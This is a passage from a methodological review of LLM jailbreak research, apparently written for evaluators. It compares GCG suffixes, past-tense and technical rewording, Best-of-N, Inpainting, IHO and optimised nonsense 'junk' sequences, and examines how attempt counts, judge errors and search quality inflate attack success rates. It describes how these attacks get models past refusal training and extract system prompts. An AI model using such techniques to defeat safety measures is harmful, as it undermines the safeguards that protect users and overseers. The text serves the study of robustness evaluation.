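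ASR depends heavily on the number of suffixes tried. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, Rajput and Subramanyam measured an ASR of 96% with 100 suffixes per request, 48% with 15 and 5% with one. If every suffix had an independent 5% chance with every request, 100 tries would succeed on 99% of requests and 15 tries on 54%, close to the measured rates. The 96% therefore comes from trying many suffixes that each usually fail.

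Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent. After 100 tries, it would count the attack as successful on 63% of the requests, even if the suffixes did nothing. The paper has no control that replaces the suffixes with random text. Four researchers read 20 of the successes and rated them 4.26 out of 5 for harmfulness on average, which is some evidence that the successes were real. But one success printed in the paper is the opening of a script for getting past security measures, and the measures it lists are words copied from the suffix.

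Rajput and Subramanyam drew 100 suffixes per request at random from the training collection and tried them on GPT-4o. At least one worked for 32% of the requests, although GCG had found these suffixes using other requests and other models. The network's own suffixes reached 45%, but with only 100 requests the confidence intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether they are better than the stored ones. A suffix can therefore work on requests other than the one it was optimised for, but a typical suffix works on only a small share of them.

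### Claims that a fixed-request score supports

A fixed-request score is well suited to comparing two methods of finding suffixes. Both search the same admissible set, so if the model, requests, judge and budget are also the same, a higher ASR means a better search. Unequal budgets can reverse the ranking. Rajput and Subramanyam report 22% for GCG on Llama-2-13B-Chat and 96% for their own method, but GCG had one suffix per request and theirs had 100. With one suffix each, GCG scores 22% and their method 5%. Their method is much faster, taking 0.04 seconds per request for all 100 suffixes, compared with 367 seconds for GCG. Which method is better depends on whether the attacker is more limited in attempts or in computation.

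Evaluators can also use the score to check whether successive versions of a model get better at refusing explicit requests. They should run a new search on each version, because ASR on stored prompts may fall only because the developer has blocked those prompts. Chao and colleagues found that a popular handwritten template worked on 90% of their requests with Vicuna and on none with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had patched those models against it. Evaluators also need to test harmless requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused more than 60% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, while Vicuna refused 9%, so part of Llama-2's resistance to jailbreaks may come from refusing too much in general.

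Finally, a high fixed-request score is enough to refute a claim that a model is robust, provided the judge is right about the successes.

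## Testing with prompts that may change the wording

An evaluator can find vulnerabilities that a fixed-request test misses by keeping the same goals and judge but letting the attack reword the request. If ASR then rises above the fixed-request result, the affix search must have missed some vulnerable goals. However, researchers rarely change only the wording. They usually also change the number of attempts or the search method, and either can raise ASR by itself.

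### Asking about the past

One very small change is to put the request in the past tense. "Explain how to open the biscuit tin without the key" becomes "How did people open biscuit tins without the key?" Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests in this way 20 times. They sent the results to eight models and counted a request as a success if the judge found at least one of the replies harmful. They repeated the scoring with three judges, two of which appear here (the direct-request column uses the GPT-4 judge):

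| Model | Direct request | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% |

Having 20 attempts explains some, but not most, of the rise. On GPT-4o, the first past-tense attempt worked for 57% of the requests, compared with 1% for the direct request. The ASR also depends heavily on the judge, and the two judges differ by 42 percentage points on R2D2. R2D2's ASR is still high under both judges, although its developers trained it specifically to withstand GCG.

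Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried GCG suffixes that Chao and colleagues had optimised on Vicuna. According to the Llama-3 70B judge, these worked for 47% of the requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o is therefore far more robust than GPT-3.5 Turbo when tested with the suffixes, but less robust when tested with past-tense requests, which worked for 65% of the requests on GPT-4o and 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The suffixes are a weak test of GPT-4o because they were optimised on a different and much older model, though reusing suffixes is the normal way to run GCG against a closed model.

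The future tense worked less well than the past. Its success rate was 61% on GPT-4o with the GPT-4 judge, but only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the past tense had reached 53%. Someone who had tried only the future tense would have thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet robust to rewording, so a test with a single kind of rewording has its own restriction error.

Putting a request in the past tense can also change its goal. A question about how people did something usually asks for much the same information as a request for instructions. But many benchmark requests ask the model to write something, such as an article or a post, and the past-tense version asks how people used to write such things. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's early reasoning models and found success rates of 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, according to the GPT-4 judge. But they noticed that many of the answers were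 less useful to an attacker. Some gave general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself, so some of the successes were for a milder goal than the original request.

Developers can fix this weakness with fine-tuning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, then tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 2% of the training examples, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5% it fell to zero, but the model then refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have had two years to do something similar, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. A model trained to refuse past-tense requests may still answer the same requests when they are reworded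 in some other way.

### Asking in technical terms

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, looked at a different feature of the wording. They collected 11,279 harmful requests, mostly from seven existing benchmarks, and labelled each one simple or complex. A simple request is a plain statement of what the user wants. A complex one uses specialist vocabulary, so it reads like a technical question. For the biscuit tin, a complex request might be "How much lateral force does a tinplate latch withstand before it disengages?"

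They sent 1,239 of these requests, all checked by hand, to 15 open-weight models. Even without a jailbreak, the average ASR was 39% for the simple requests and 50% for the complex ones. When they tested the requests with 70 known jailbreaks, the complex ones still had a higher ASR, by 9 percentage points on average and by up to 26 with some jailbreaks.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the simple and complex requests aren't the same goals worded in two ways. Some complex requests came from existing benchmarks, while a language model made others from simple requests and wrote the rest from scratch for particular categories of risk. The complex requests may therefore ask for things that models are more willing to discuss anyway. Some may also be closer to legitimate technical questions, so answering them is less clearly a failure. A better test would have compared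 each simple request with a complex version of itself.

If even part of the 11-point gap is due to wording, then wording affects results on fixed-request benchmarks before any attack begins. Each goal in these benchmarks is written as one sentence, and another writer might have used a more technical one that models answer more often. An affix attack keeps the original sentence, so its success rate may depend partly on that wording.

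### Letting another model write the whole prompt

An attacker can change more than tense and vocabulary. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) let a second language model write the entire message. An ordinary chat model writes from left to right, so it predicts an answer from a prompt. The second model is a diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text, so it can take the opening of an answer and propose prompts that might have come before it. They call the attack Inpainting, after the technique of filling in missing parts of a picture.

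Like GCG, Inpainting starts from the target prefix for each goal, written y* here. Unlike GCG, it doesn't keep the request, and draws complete prompts x from the distribution

p(x | y*)

It draws prompts without using the model under attack, so the same prompts can be tried on any model. Drawing many prompts, like trying many suffixes, raises the chance that at least one works. If one prompt in a thousand works, 2,000 independent prompts have about an 86% chance of including one that does.

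Lüdke and colleagues attribute the attack's success to overlap in language models' training data. Since most models learn from similar text, they should largely agree on which prompts lead to which answers, so a prompt that looks natural to one model should work on others. The paper proves a lower bound on the success rate that depends on how closely the second model and the target each match a common distribution. The bound is informative only when the share of natural prompts that work exceeds the second model's error, and the experiments measure attack success rate (ASR), not these quantities.

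They drew 2,000 prompts for each of the 100 JailbreakBench goals and tested them on six open models. Three were versions of Llama 3 8B trained further to resist attacks. LAT, or latent adversarial training, teaches the model to behave safely even when its internal activations are disturbed. Circuit Breakers disrupts the model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful content, which often makes the output incoherent. MixAT trains on both adversarial text and disturbances to the embeddings. StrongREJECT scored the answers, and a goal counted as vulnerable if any answer scored above 0.5.

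| Attack | What the attack may send | LAT | Circuit Breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | The request and a suffix | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| PAIR | Any prompt | 14% | 7% | 1% |
| Best-of-N | The request with random changes to its characters | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Paraphrasing | The request in other words | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| Inpainting | Any prompt | 98% | 100% | 88% |

On Llama 3 8B without the additional training, GCG reached 70% and Inpainting 100%.

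The main results mostly hold when the judge or benchmark changes, although changing the judge nearly halved the score on MixAT. With the HarmBench judge and the same goals, Inpainting scored 82% on LAT, 91% on Circuit Breakers and 45% on MixAT. With the HarmBench requests and the StrongREJECT judge, it scored 89.5%, 87% and 68.5%, respectively.

Lüdke and colleagues also tested GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, with its reasoning set to the minimum. This time each attack had 100 prompts per goal. Inpainting succeeded on 53% of the goals, Best-of-N on 13%, GCG on 4%, and PGD, another suffix attack, on 1%. GCG and PGD had to reuse suffixes optimised on Llama 3 8B, which puts them at a disadvantage. Best-of-N and Inpainting are easier to compare with each other, because neither adapts its prompts to the target.

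### How much of the gap is due to the wording?

The table shows a gap of 78 to 92 percentage points between GCG and Inpainting. The fixed request hid that much vulnerability only if the two methods were equally good at searching their admissible sets, had the same number of attempts and gave the judge the same opportunities for error.

An attack that can write any prompt may still fail to find the ones that work. PAIR did slightly worse than GCG on LAT and no better on the other two models. It had only 20 attempts per goal, and *LIAR* (2024) attributes most of PAIR's success to the number of prompts it samples at the start, not to its later refinements. Inpainting can also search badly. When Lüdke and colleagues replaced the second model with one trained on about a thirtieth as much text, ASR fell from 98% to 3% on LAT, and to 39% on Circuit Breakers and 5% on MixAT. The admissible set and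 the number of prompts didn't change, so the whole fall on LAT is search error. An evaluator who had used only the weaker model would have concluded that LAT resists free prompts better than suffixes.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced Best-of-N, an attack that scrambles letters, changes capitals and alters characters at random until one version of the request succeeds. The request stays recognisable and is never rephrased, yet Best-of-N reached 77% on Circuit Breakers, compared with 8% for GCG. Most of the gap between GCG and Inpainting on that model could therefore come from making many slightly different attempts, without any real rewording.

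This is still technically a restriction error, because a test that keeps the request word for word also excludes misspelled versions, but it's much narrower than it first appears from the table. It also doesn't explain the results for LAT and MixAT, where Best-of-N had the same 2,000 attempts as Inpainting but reached only 6% on LAT and 2% on MixAT.

### What repeated attempts contribute

Hughes and colleagues tested 159 HarmBench requests, using up to 10,000 altered versions of each. When they sent each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, unaltered, 0.6% succeeded. With Best-of-N, which samples randomly altered versions, ASR was 41% after 100 samples and 78% after 10,000. Repeating the unaltered request also raised ASR, but much less. With 500 samples, random changes gave 3.5 to 22 times the ASR of plain repetition on the three models compared.

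When the researchers resent a successful prompt, however, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. Best-of-N therefore benefits from both the changes to the prompt and the randomness of the model's answers.

They found that ASR rose with the number of samples N roughly according to

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted for each model. As N grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and ASR approaches 100%. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 samples predicted the ASR after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points for text prompts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the relationship is a clean power law, and attributes a reported change in the curve at large N to the limited size of the datasets. Whichever curve is right, a Best-of-N score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports N.

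A large N also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, just as trying many suffixes per request does. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), people checked 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5, from five kinds of attack on four models, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. The paper identifies Best-of-N in particular as an attack that benefits from such errors.

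Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer themselves and found an attack success rate of 52% against Circuit Breakers after 10,000 samples. Lüdke and colleagues report 73.5% for the same model after 2,000 samples, also on HarmBench requests but without human checks. The comparison is rough because the sets of requests were not identical, but Hughes and colleagues should have found the higher rate, since they used five times as many samples.

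The low Best-of-N scores on LAT and MixAT give some reassurance about the judge, since it had 2,000 chances per goal to wrongly flag a response there too, and it flagged almost nothing. This check is only partial, because these models may have refused nearly all the altered requests, and refusals are easy to classify. Free prompts may produce more borderline answers, which are harder to classify.

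### Paraphrases and a rerun with equal attempts

Lüdke and colleagues ran another experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. A version of Llama 3 8B that doesn't refuse harmful requests paraphrased each one 2,000 times, with instructions to change the vocabulary and sentence structure but not the underlying goal. These paraphrases succeeded for 59% of the goals on LAT, 41% on Circuit Breakers and 20% on MixAT. The standard version of Llama 3 8B refused to paraphrase many of the requests, but its paraphrases still succeeded for 34%, 28% and 12%. All six figures are higher than GCG's.

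The paraphrasing model did no optimisation and received no information about the target. With the same number of attempts and the same judge as Best-of-N, it did much better on LAT (59% against 6%) and MixAT (20% against 2%), but worse on Circuit Breakers (41% against 77%). For LAT and MixAT, this is good evidence that rewording succeeds on some goals where misspelling the original request fails. Sending the unchanged request 2,000 times, as in the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, would have been a useful further control.

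Paraphrasing still falls well short of Inpainting. One reason may be that prompts sampled to fit a harmful answer are better at obtaining one. Another may be that Inpainting has no instruction to preserve the goal. For a request to write a blackmail message, one prompt printed in the paper asks for an "alert" about receiving such a message. For a request to write a hateful speech, another asks for a definition of hate speech and then an example. The model's replies were harmful enough to count as successes, but the prompts asked for something milder than the benchmark did.

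Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, a follow-up from the same research group, reran several of the attacks with 512 answers from the target per goal. They had found a bug in the original code for Inpainting, since fixed, and used the corrected version. They also raised the threshold for a success from 0.5 to 0.8, because higher thresholds reduce the judge's false positives, and reported both results. These are the figures for 60 of the JailbreakBench goals:

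| Attack | LAT, above 0.5 | LAT, above 0.8 | Circuit Breakers, above 0.5 | Circuit Breakers, above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 48% | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Best-of-N | 0% | 0% | 55% | 5% |
| Inpainting | 80% | 17% | 83% | 32% |
| IHO | 100% | 55% | 100% | 62% |

The gap between GCG and Inpainting on LAT was 78 points in the original experiment. Here it is 32 points at the lower threshold and 7 points, or about four goals out of 60, at the higher one. The advantage of free prompts is clearer on Circuit Breakers, but Best-of-N's high score there nearly disappears at the higher threshold. On Qwen 2.5 7B, which has no special training against attacks, GCG beat Inpainting by 85% to 68% at the higher threshold. This is another hardness inversion, which suggests a worse search or errors by the judge.

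GCG and Inpainting had equal numbers of answers, but their total effort differed. GCG also ran a long optimisation on each target, while Inpainting wrote its prompts without using the target.

Limbach and colleagues' attack, IHO, also has a second model write the whole prompt, but trains that model on which of its earlier prompts obtained harmful answers. It therefore searches the same kind of admissible set as Inpainting, and it raises ASR at the higher threshold from 17% to 55% on LAT and from 32% to 62% on Circuit Breakers. On GLM-5.3-Flash, a 2026 commercial model with its own content filter, Inpainting reached 27.5% with 128 attempts per goal, and a version of IHO trained on that model reached 85%. Inpainting thus seems to have missed many vulnerable goals. Since IHO learns from StrongREJECT's scores, it may also learn to exploit that judge's errors. With the HarmBench judge and 40 goals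 held out of training, its advantage over Inpainting was smaller, at 53% against 33% on LAT and 60% against 50% on Circuit Breakers.

For Inpainting on Circuit Breakers, one of the researchers read all 65 answers that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8. Counting only the answers this researcher found harmful reduced ASR further, from 36.7% to 11.7%. GCG had no answers above 0.8 on that model, so the difference between the two attacks was about 12 points, compared with 92 in the original table. The true difference could be larger, because the check excluded answers with lower scores and the rerun allowed fewer attempts.

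### The missing direct test

A direct test would use the same second model, number of prompts and judge twice, once with the request fixed inside the prompt and once with its wording free to change. Lüdke and colleagues tried something close to this. They fixed the opening of the prompt, let the second model write only the rest, and say this reduced the success rate. They give no figures and don't say which models or how many goals they tested.

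Even with figures, the result would need careful interpretation. Fixing the opening reportedly made the prompts less diverse and sometimes led the model to produce a refusal straight after the opening. If the refusals came from the model that writes the prompts, the fixed opening made it search worse as well as giving it fewer prompts to choose from. The fall in ASR would then combine restriction error with a larger search error.

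The paraphrasing experiment is the best available evidence on the effect of wording alone. It suggests that fixing the request causes a substantial error on LAT and a smaller one on MixAT, though no human check of the answers has confirmed the size of either error. On Circuit Breakers, much of the apparent effect of free wording could come from repeated attempts and generous judging. The evidence doesn't justify attributing the full difference between GCG's 20%, 8% and 1% and Inpainting's 98%, 100% and 88% to fixing the request.

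### Fluent prompts only

The reworded prompts in these experiments are all readable. Lüdke and colleagues measured the perplexity of Inpainting's prompts and found it similar to that of ordinary chatbot questions and of the JailbreakBench requests themselves. A filter that blocks improbable text would therefore let most of them through. In later work, Lüdke and colleagues report that training on such prompts can make a model more resistant to them.

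The prompts' readability also limits what the results can establish. Inpainting can in principle write any prompt up to a certain length, but it mostly produces text that resembles its training data and almost never a meaningless string, so the test covers mainly the fluent part of the admissible set. A model could refuse all 2,000 of these prompts and still respond to an optimised sequence of tokens that reads as nonsense and contains no request.

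## Testing with token sequences that contain no request

A junk sequence is a string of optimised tokens that reads as nonsense and states no request. One sent to the office chatbot would look like word fragments, brackets and stray punctuation with no visible connection to biscuits, yet the chatbot would explain how to open the tin. Neither fixed-request attacks nor fluent free prompts cover such messages.

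### Forcing a model to repeat exact text

GCG's 2023 test on AdvBench's harmful strings already worked without a request, since 20 optimised tokens made up the whole message. The strings are short, at 16 tokens on average. In the parallel test on harmful requests, the 20 tokens followed the request, and any reasonable attempt at an answer counted. Both tests covered 100 items and also tried AutoPrompt, the older search method that GCG extends:

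| Search method | Model | Exact string, no request | Request plus suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna-7B | 88% | 99% |
| GCG | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | Vicuna-7B | 25% | 95% |
| AutoPrompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 45% |

On Llama-2, GCG did about as well without a request as with one, while AutoPrompt did far worse without one. The two methods are nearly the same, except that at each step AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tries replacements only there, while GCG tries them at many positions. An evaluator with only AutoPrompt would have concluded that sequences without a request have almost no effect on Llama-2. But GCG succeeded 57% of the time, so at least 54 percentage points of AutoPrompt's failure rate were due to search error.

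The two columns measure different tasks, so the near-tie on Llama-2 doesn't prove that the request is unimportant. Repeating a 16-token sentence may be easier than writing a full harmful answer. It may also be harder, because only one exact wording counts.

In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used GCG to force many other kinds of output, mostly from Llama-2-7B-Chat. With 256 optimised tokens, they made the model write a preselected series of random digits every time. They also made it swear, name a fictional character as president of the United States, and reveal the confidential instructions in its system prompt. Some of their attacks did include readable text, such as a customer's refund request in plain English before the optimised tokens.

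They define attack success rate (ASR) as the share of the target text that reappears in the answer, averaged over 50 answers, so a figure of 83% for the false claim about the president doesn't mean that 83% of attempts succeeded. They also found that longer targets needed longer attacks, and take this as support for the theorem by Wolf and colleagues. This is weak support, because the prompt length in that theorem doesn't depend on the target's length.

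Many of the strings imitate program code, and others blur the boundary between the user's message and the model's answer. Some contain "glitch tokens", vocabulary entries that rarely appear in the training text. None of these features seems essential. Strings without any letters still made the model repeat its system prompt, with an overlap of 80%, compared with about 70% for strings of ordinary characters.

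Forcing the first words of an answer doesn't always control the rest. Some outputs that began by swearing at the user continued with a statement that the model didn't understand or a request for more polite language. Attacks that optimise for a target prefix have the same weakness.

### Is harmful text harder to force?

If safety training protected a model against nonsense prompts, it should be harder to use them to make the model produce harmful text than harmless text. Cherepanova and Zou (2024) tested this in *Talking Nonsense*. They took 200 target texts from each of four sources. For each target, they used GCG to search for a 20-token message that contained no request but would make the model reproduce the target exactly.

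| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | Company emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

Harmful strings were the easiest outputs to force from all four models. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that safety training may not work on prompts so unlike its training examples.

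The table alone doesn't establish this, because the four kinds of text also differ in length and predictability. On Vicuna 7B, the search succeeded for 91% of targets of up to ten tokens, but for fewer than 20% of those longer than 22 tokens. On Llama-2 7B, the figures were 71% and under 10%. Wikipedia and AdvBench, the sources with the most predictable text, were also the easiest, although the researchers saw no clear trend across individual targets. With random tokens as the target, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. Harmful strings may therefore have come first because they were short or formulaic. A fair comparison would match each harmful string with a harmless one of similar length and probability.

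Another measurement partly controls for this. They asked the models in plain English to repeat each target, then compared how probable the target was after this instruction and after the nonsense. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average negative log-probability per token of the harmful strings was 2.5 after the plain instruction and 0.48 after the nonsense, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 8% and 62%. For the Wikipedia sentences, the values were 1.9 and 0.60. (The paper labels these values perplexities, but a perplexity can't be below 1, so they must be logarithms.)

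Both Llama-2 models assigned harmful strings the lowest probability of the four kinds of text after a plain instruction, but the highest after nonsense. We would expect this if safety training changes how the models respond to readable prompts but not to nonsense. The evidence is weaker if the averages cover only the successful nonsense prompts, as the paper's wording suggests, because that would make nonsense look more effective than it was.

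The successful prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke over 70% of them, changing two or more broke over 90%, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. If someone stores junk sequences to test later models, a different tokeniser or a copying error that changes one token may sharply lower the ASR even though the model is no more robust than before.

### Searching for the whole message

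In May 2026, Rando and Vaiter combined the two kinds of GCG test in a task they call "junking". The message contained no request, as in the test on harmful strings. They optimised it only to produce the opening of a compliant answer, as in the test on requests, so the attacker didn't need to know the answer in advance.

If x is the whole user message and t_1 … t_m are the tokens of the target prefix, the quantity to minimise is

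F(x) = −Σ log p(t_i | x, t_1 … t_(i−1))

This is the GCG loss with the request removed.

The search is deliberately very simple, because if a crude search succeeds, working sequences can't be very hard to find. It starts with 100 exclamation-mark tokens. It then goes through the positions in order, tries five random tokens at each, and keeps the best one if it lowers F. After the last position, it returns to the first. It doesn't use gradients, and its budget of 100,000 evaluations per target allows 200 visits to each position.

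The experiments used four open models and 50 target prefixes from AdvBench. A language model judged each answer on two scales from 1 to 10, one for harmfulness and one for how well the answer continued the target prefix. Only an answer that scored 10 on both counted as a success, but the search had many chances to produce one because the result was based on the best answer found at any point in the search.

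| Model | ASR | Mean evaluations for a success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,182 | 34,573 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 62% | 33,536 | 33,548 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,229 | 32,729 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,272 | 28,374 |

The first three rates correspond to 26, 31 and 32 successes out of 50 targets, so their order could be due to chance, but Mistral's 45 is clearly higher. The standard deviations are large, exceeding the mean on two of the models, so some targets were far easier than others. Rando and Vaiter don't report how often each model answers the same 50 requests when asked directly. Without that baseline, it's hard to tell how much of Mistral's high rate is specific to nonsense prompts.

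Rando and Vaiter also found that the median answer began with almost exactly the intended words on all four models. Single-token changes seemed to matter little. At each step, the best of the five replacements usually left F close to its lowest value so far, which they take to suggest that the effect is spread over many tokens. Cherepanova and Zou found such sequences fragile, but they used a different test. They made random changes to 20-token sequences and checked whether the model still reproduced the target word for word, whereas Rando and Vaiter measured how the best of five changes to a 100-token sequence affected F.

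Finally, they found that the junk sequences had much higher perplexity than ordinary conversations of similar length. The two distributions were clearly separate, so a perplexity filter could probably catch the junk sequences. The gap was even larger than the one reported for suffix attacks, where part of the prompt is still readable.

### Why junking is harder but often works

A suffix only has to prevent a refusal when the prompt already contains the request. If the request is removed, the search also has to find tokens that make the model mention the right topic.

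Suppose the target prefix is "Sure, here is how to open the biscuit tin without the key", and four of its words identify the topic. If the request is in the prompt, the model might give each of these words a probability of 90%, so together they add only 0.4 to the loss. If nothing in the prompt mentions the topic, each word might have a probability of one in 10,000, and together they would add 36.8. These numbers are invented, and in practice "biscuit" would make "tin" likely without any help, but they illustrate how much further the search has to reduce the loss. Rando and Vaiter say they needed 100 tokens because this context was missing, whereas suffixes usually have about 20.

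The search can still succeed because it can build the sequence gradually. Any token that makes one word of the target prefix slightly more likely lowers F, and the search keeps it. On average, F came close to zero within about 10,000 steps, half the budget. One working sequence is also enough, even if it is unreadable and looks nothing like a request.

Once the model has written the target prefix, the rest of the response is easier to elicit because the text the model is continuing now includes the topic. A model that has just written "Sure, here is how to open the biscuit tin" needs no further information from the junk sequence to explain how.

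### How far the result goes

The junk sequence contains no request, but the search objective supplies one, because the search scores every candidate using a target prefix that restates the request. An attacker would still have to write down the goal before the search could begin, and would need a new search for each goal. The experiment shows that the user's message need not state the goal in readable words. It doesn't show that harmful answers emerge from nonsense that nobody has optimised to produce them.

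The claim that junking is harder than a suffix attack also needs a better comparison. Rando and Vaiter compared their results with those of Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion instead of running a suffix attack themselves. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used a similar random search and reached an ASR of 100% with far fewer evaluations, but their attack included an elaborate handwritten template as well as the request. A template combined with random search also did far better than GCG in tests by Chao and colleagues, so the template may explain much of the difference that Rando and Vaiter attribute to the request.

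Comparing Rando and Vaiter's numbers with GCG's budget is also inconclusive. Their successful searches needed 18,000 to 49,000 evaluations on average, well below the 256,000 model runs per request in GCG's original experiments, but that figure is the total GCG was allowed, not the number it needed before its first success. The obvious control is to run their search twice with the same number of tokens, once with the request in front and once without it.

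It is also unclear how many of the sequences a user could type, because the experiment placed token numbers directly in the user's part of the chat. Geiping and colleagues point out that some token sequences change when someone converts them to text and tokenises it again. A sequence that a user can't produce by typing isn't in U, the set of prompts a user could send, so it can't count towards V(U).

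All four models have around seven billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, so the results may not hold for the much larger models of 2026. The search also needs access to the model's probabilities. For these reasons, and because the sequences are easy to detect, Rando and Vaiter say that junking "should not be interpreted as a realistic threat model". They present it as a diagnostic test of whether safety-trained models still respond to such sequences.

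### Natural backdoors

Rando and Vaiter interpret the junk sequences as "natural backdoors". An ordinary backdoor is a trigger that someone plants during training, so that the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. A natural backdoor would be a trigger that arose during training by accident. Their evidence is that a simple search finds the sequences and that the sequences are extremely improbable.

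The sequences' improbability is weak evidence about where they came from. The search draws replacement tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary and never rewards readable text, so it would produce improbable sequences under almost any explanation. Cherepanova and Zou found that their nonsense prompts were about as improbable as random tokens, but random tokens usually just make a model reply that the question doesn't make sense.

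The same kind of search that finds nonsense sequences producing harmful answers can also force a model to output random digits, which have nothing to do with harm. This is evidence against calling the sequences "backdoors" in the sense that training has tied them to harmful behaviour, because harmful targets should then be special in some way. If "backdoor" just means any nonsense that obtains a harmful answer, every successful sequence is one by definition, and the term doesn't explain why the sequence works.

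### A gap in safety training

Another explanation is that optimised nonsense can force a model to begin its response in almost any way, and safety training fails to prevent this because it used mostly readable requests. On this account, the model lacks training that makes it refuse in this situation, rather than having a special trigger for harmful behaviour. Cherepanova and Zou favour this explanation, and their comparison of plain instructions with nonsense supports it.

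Safety training does affect responses to some nonsense, at least when it contains alarming words. Geiping and colleagues also searched for strings that would make Llama-2 refuse, regardless of the text before them. The strings they found were mostly nonsense but contained words associated with weapons and violence, and the model responded with its standard refusal.

Training can also make particular content harder to force. Cherepanova and Zou tested a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They could force it to produce 36% of 60 factual statements about the books, compared with 66% for the original model. The training to forget had made the statements themselves less probable. Refusal training mainly teaches a model how to respond to certain requests, so the harmful text may remain just as easy to force by other means.

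### An encoded request

A third possibility is that the nonsense isn't meaningless to the model. It may work as a request in a form that people can't read. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found nonsense that had nearly the same effect as an ordinary prompt. They took a harmless prompt p*, sampled 100 answers to it, and searched for another prompt p that made the same answers as likely as possible. This approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

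d(p* ‖ p) = E[log P(answer | p*) − log P(answer | p)]

E averages over answers to the original prompt, and the divergence is zero if both prompts produce exactly the same distribution of answers. For a prompt about two ways to aerate soil, GPT-4's readable guess at the original had a divergence of 19.4, while the optimised nonsense had 3.7. By this measure, the nonsense was a better substitute than an English sentence with almost the same meaning.

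Melamed and colleagues then took 100 of these "evil twins" optimised on Vicuna and tested them on other models. GPT-4 scored each answer on whether it fitted the original prompt. The twins received the top score for 62 prompts on GPT-4, 75 on Gemini Pro and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71 on Vicuna-7B itself. That so many worked on unrelated models suggests they don't only exploit a quirk of Vicuna.

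However, the search for these twins started from GPT-4's readable guesses, and many twins still contain important words from them. The twin for the soil prompt includes "aerate soil", from which any model could infer the topic. The search also worked better from a readable guess. It found a twin with lower divergence than the guess for 92% of the prompts, compared with only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. Rando and Vaiter's sequences started from exclamation marks, and they report no test on other models, so it isn't known whether junk sequences transfer in the same way.

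*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) provides further evidence that models can recover meaning from unreadable text. Its search turned readable passages into noisy versions but left the questions about them in plain English. With the noisy passages, models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on another. These noisy passages also came from readable ones, so they may preserve clues that text from a search starting with exclamation marks would lack.

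Geiping and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They replaced the name "Sam Altman" in a request for a joke with optimised nonsense, while blocking the name's own tokens. Llama-2-13B-Chat still told a joke about Sam Altman, so the nonsense conveyed the name, although it began with letters close to "Sam". This is a single example, and they found such replacements moderately hard to produce.

*À la recherche du sens perdu* (2025) suggests one way this could work. Models can already read words with filler characters between the letters, so they may be able to strip out noise or undo a simple substitution and recover the original concept. The paper calls this pure speculation.

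Some evidence makes it less likely that the model simply translates a nonsense prompt into an ordinary request. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier work in which machine-made prompts often took a different path through a model's layers from comparable natural ones. Cherepanova and Zou found that nonsense prompts, natural prompts and random tokens formed separate clusters in Llama-2's internal representations. But these differences might reflect the unusual form of the text and not its content.

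Their prompts did contain some clues to the target text. On average, about two of the 20 tokens also occurred in it, and prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained pieces of the word "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the targets. But prompts that shared more tokens with their target were not significantly more successful, so visible clues don't explain which prompts work, though a model might use clues that people can't recognise.

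### What gibberish can steer

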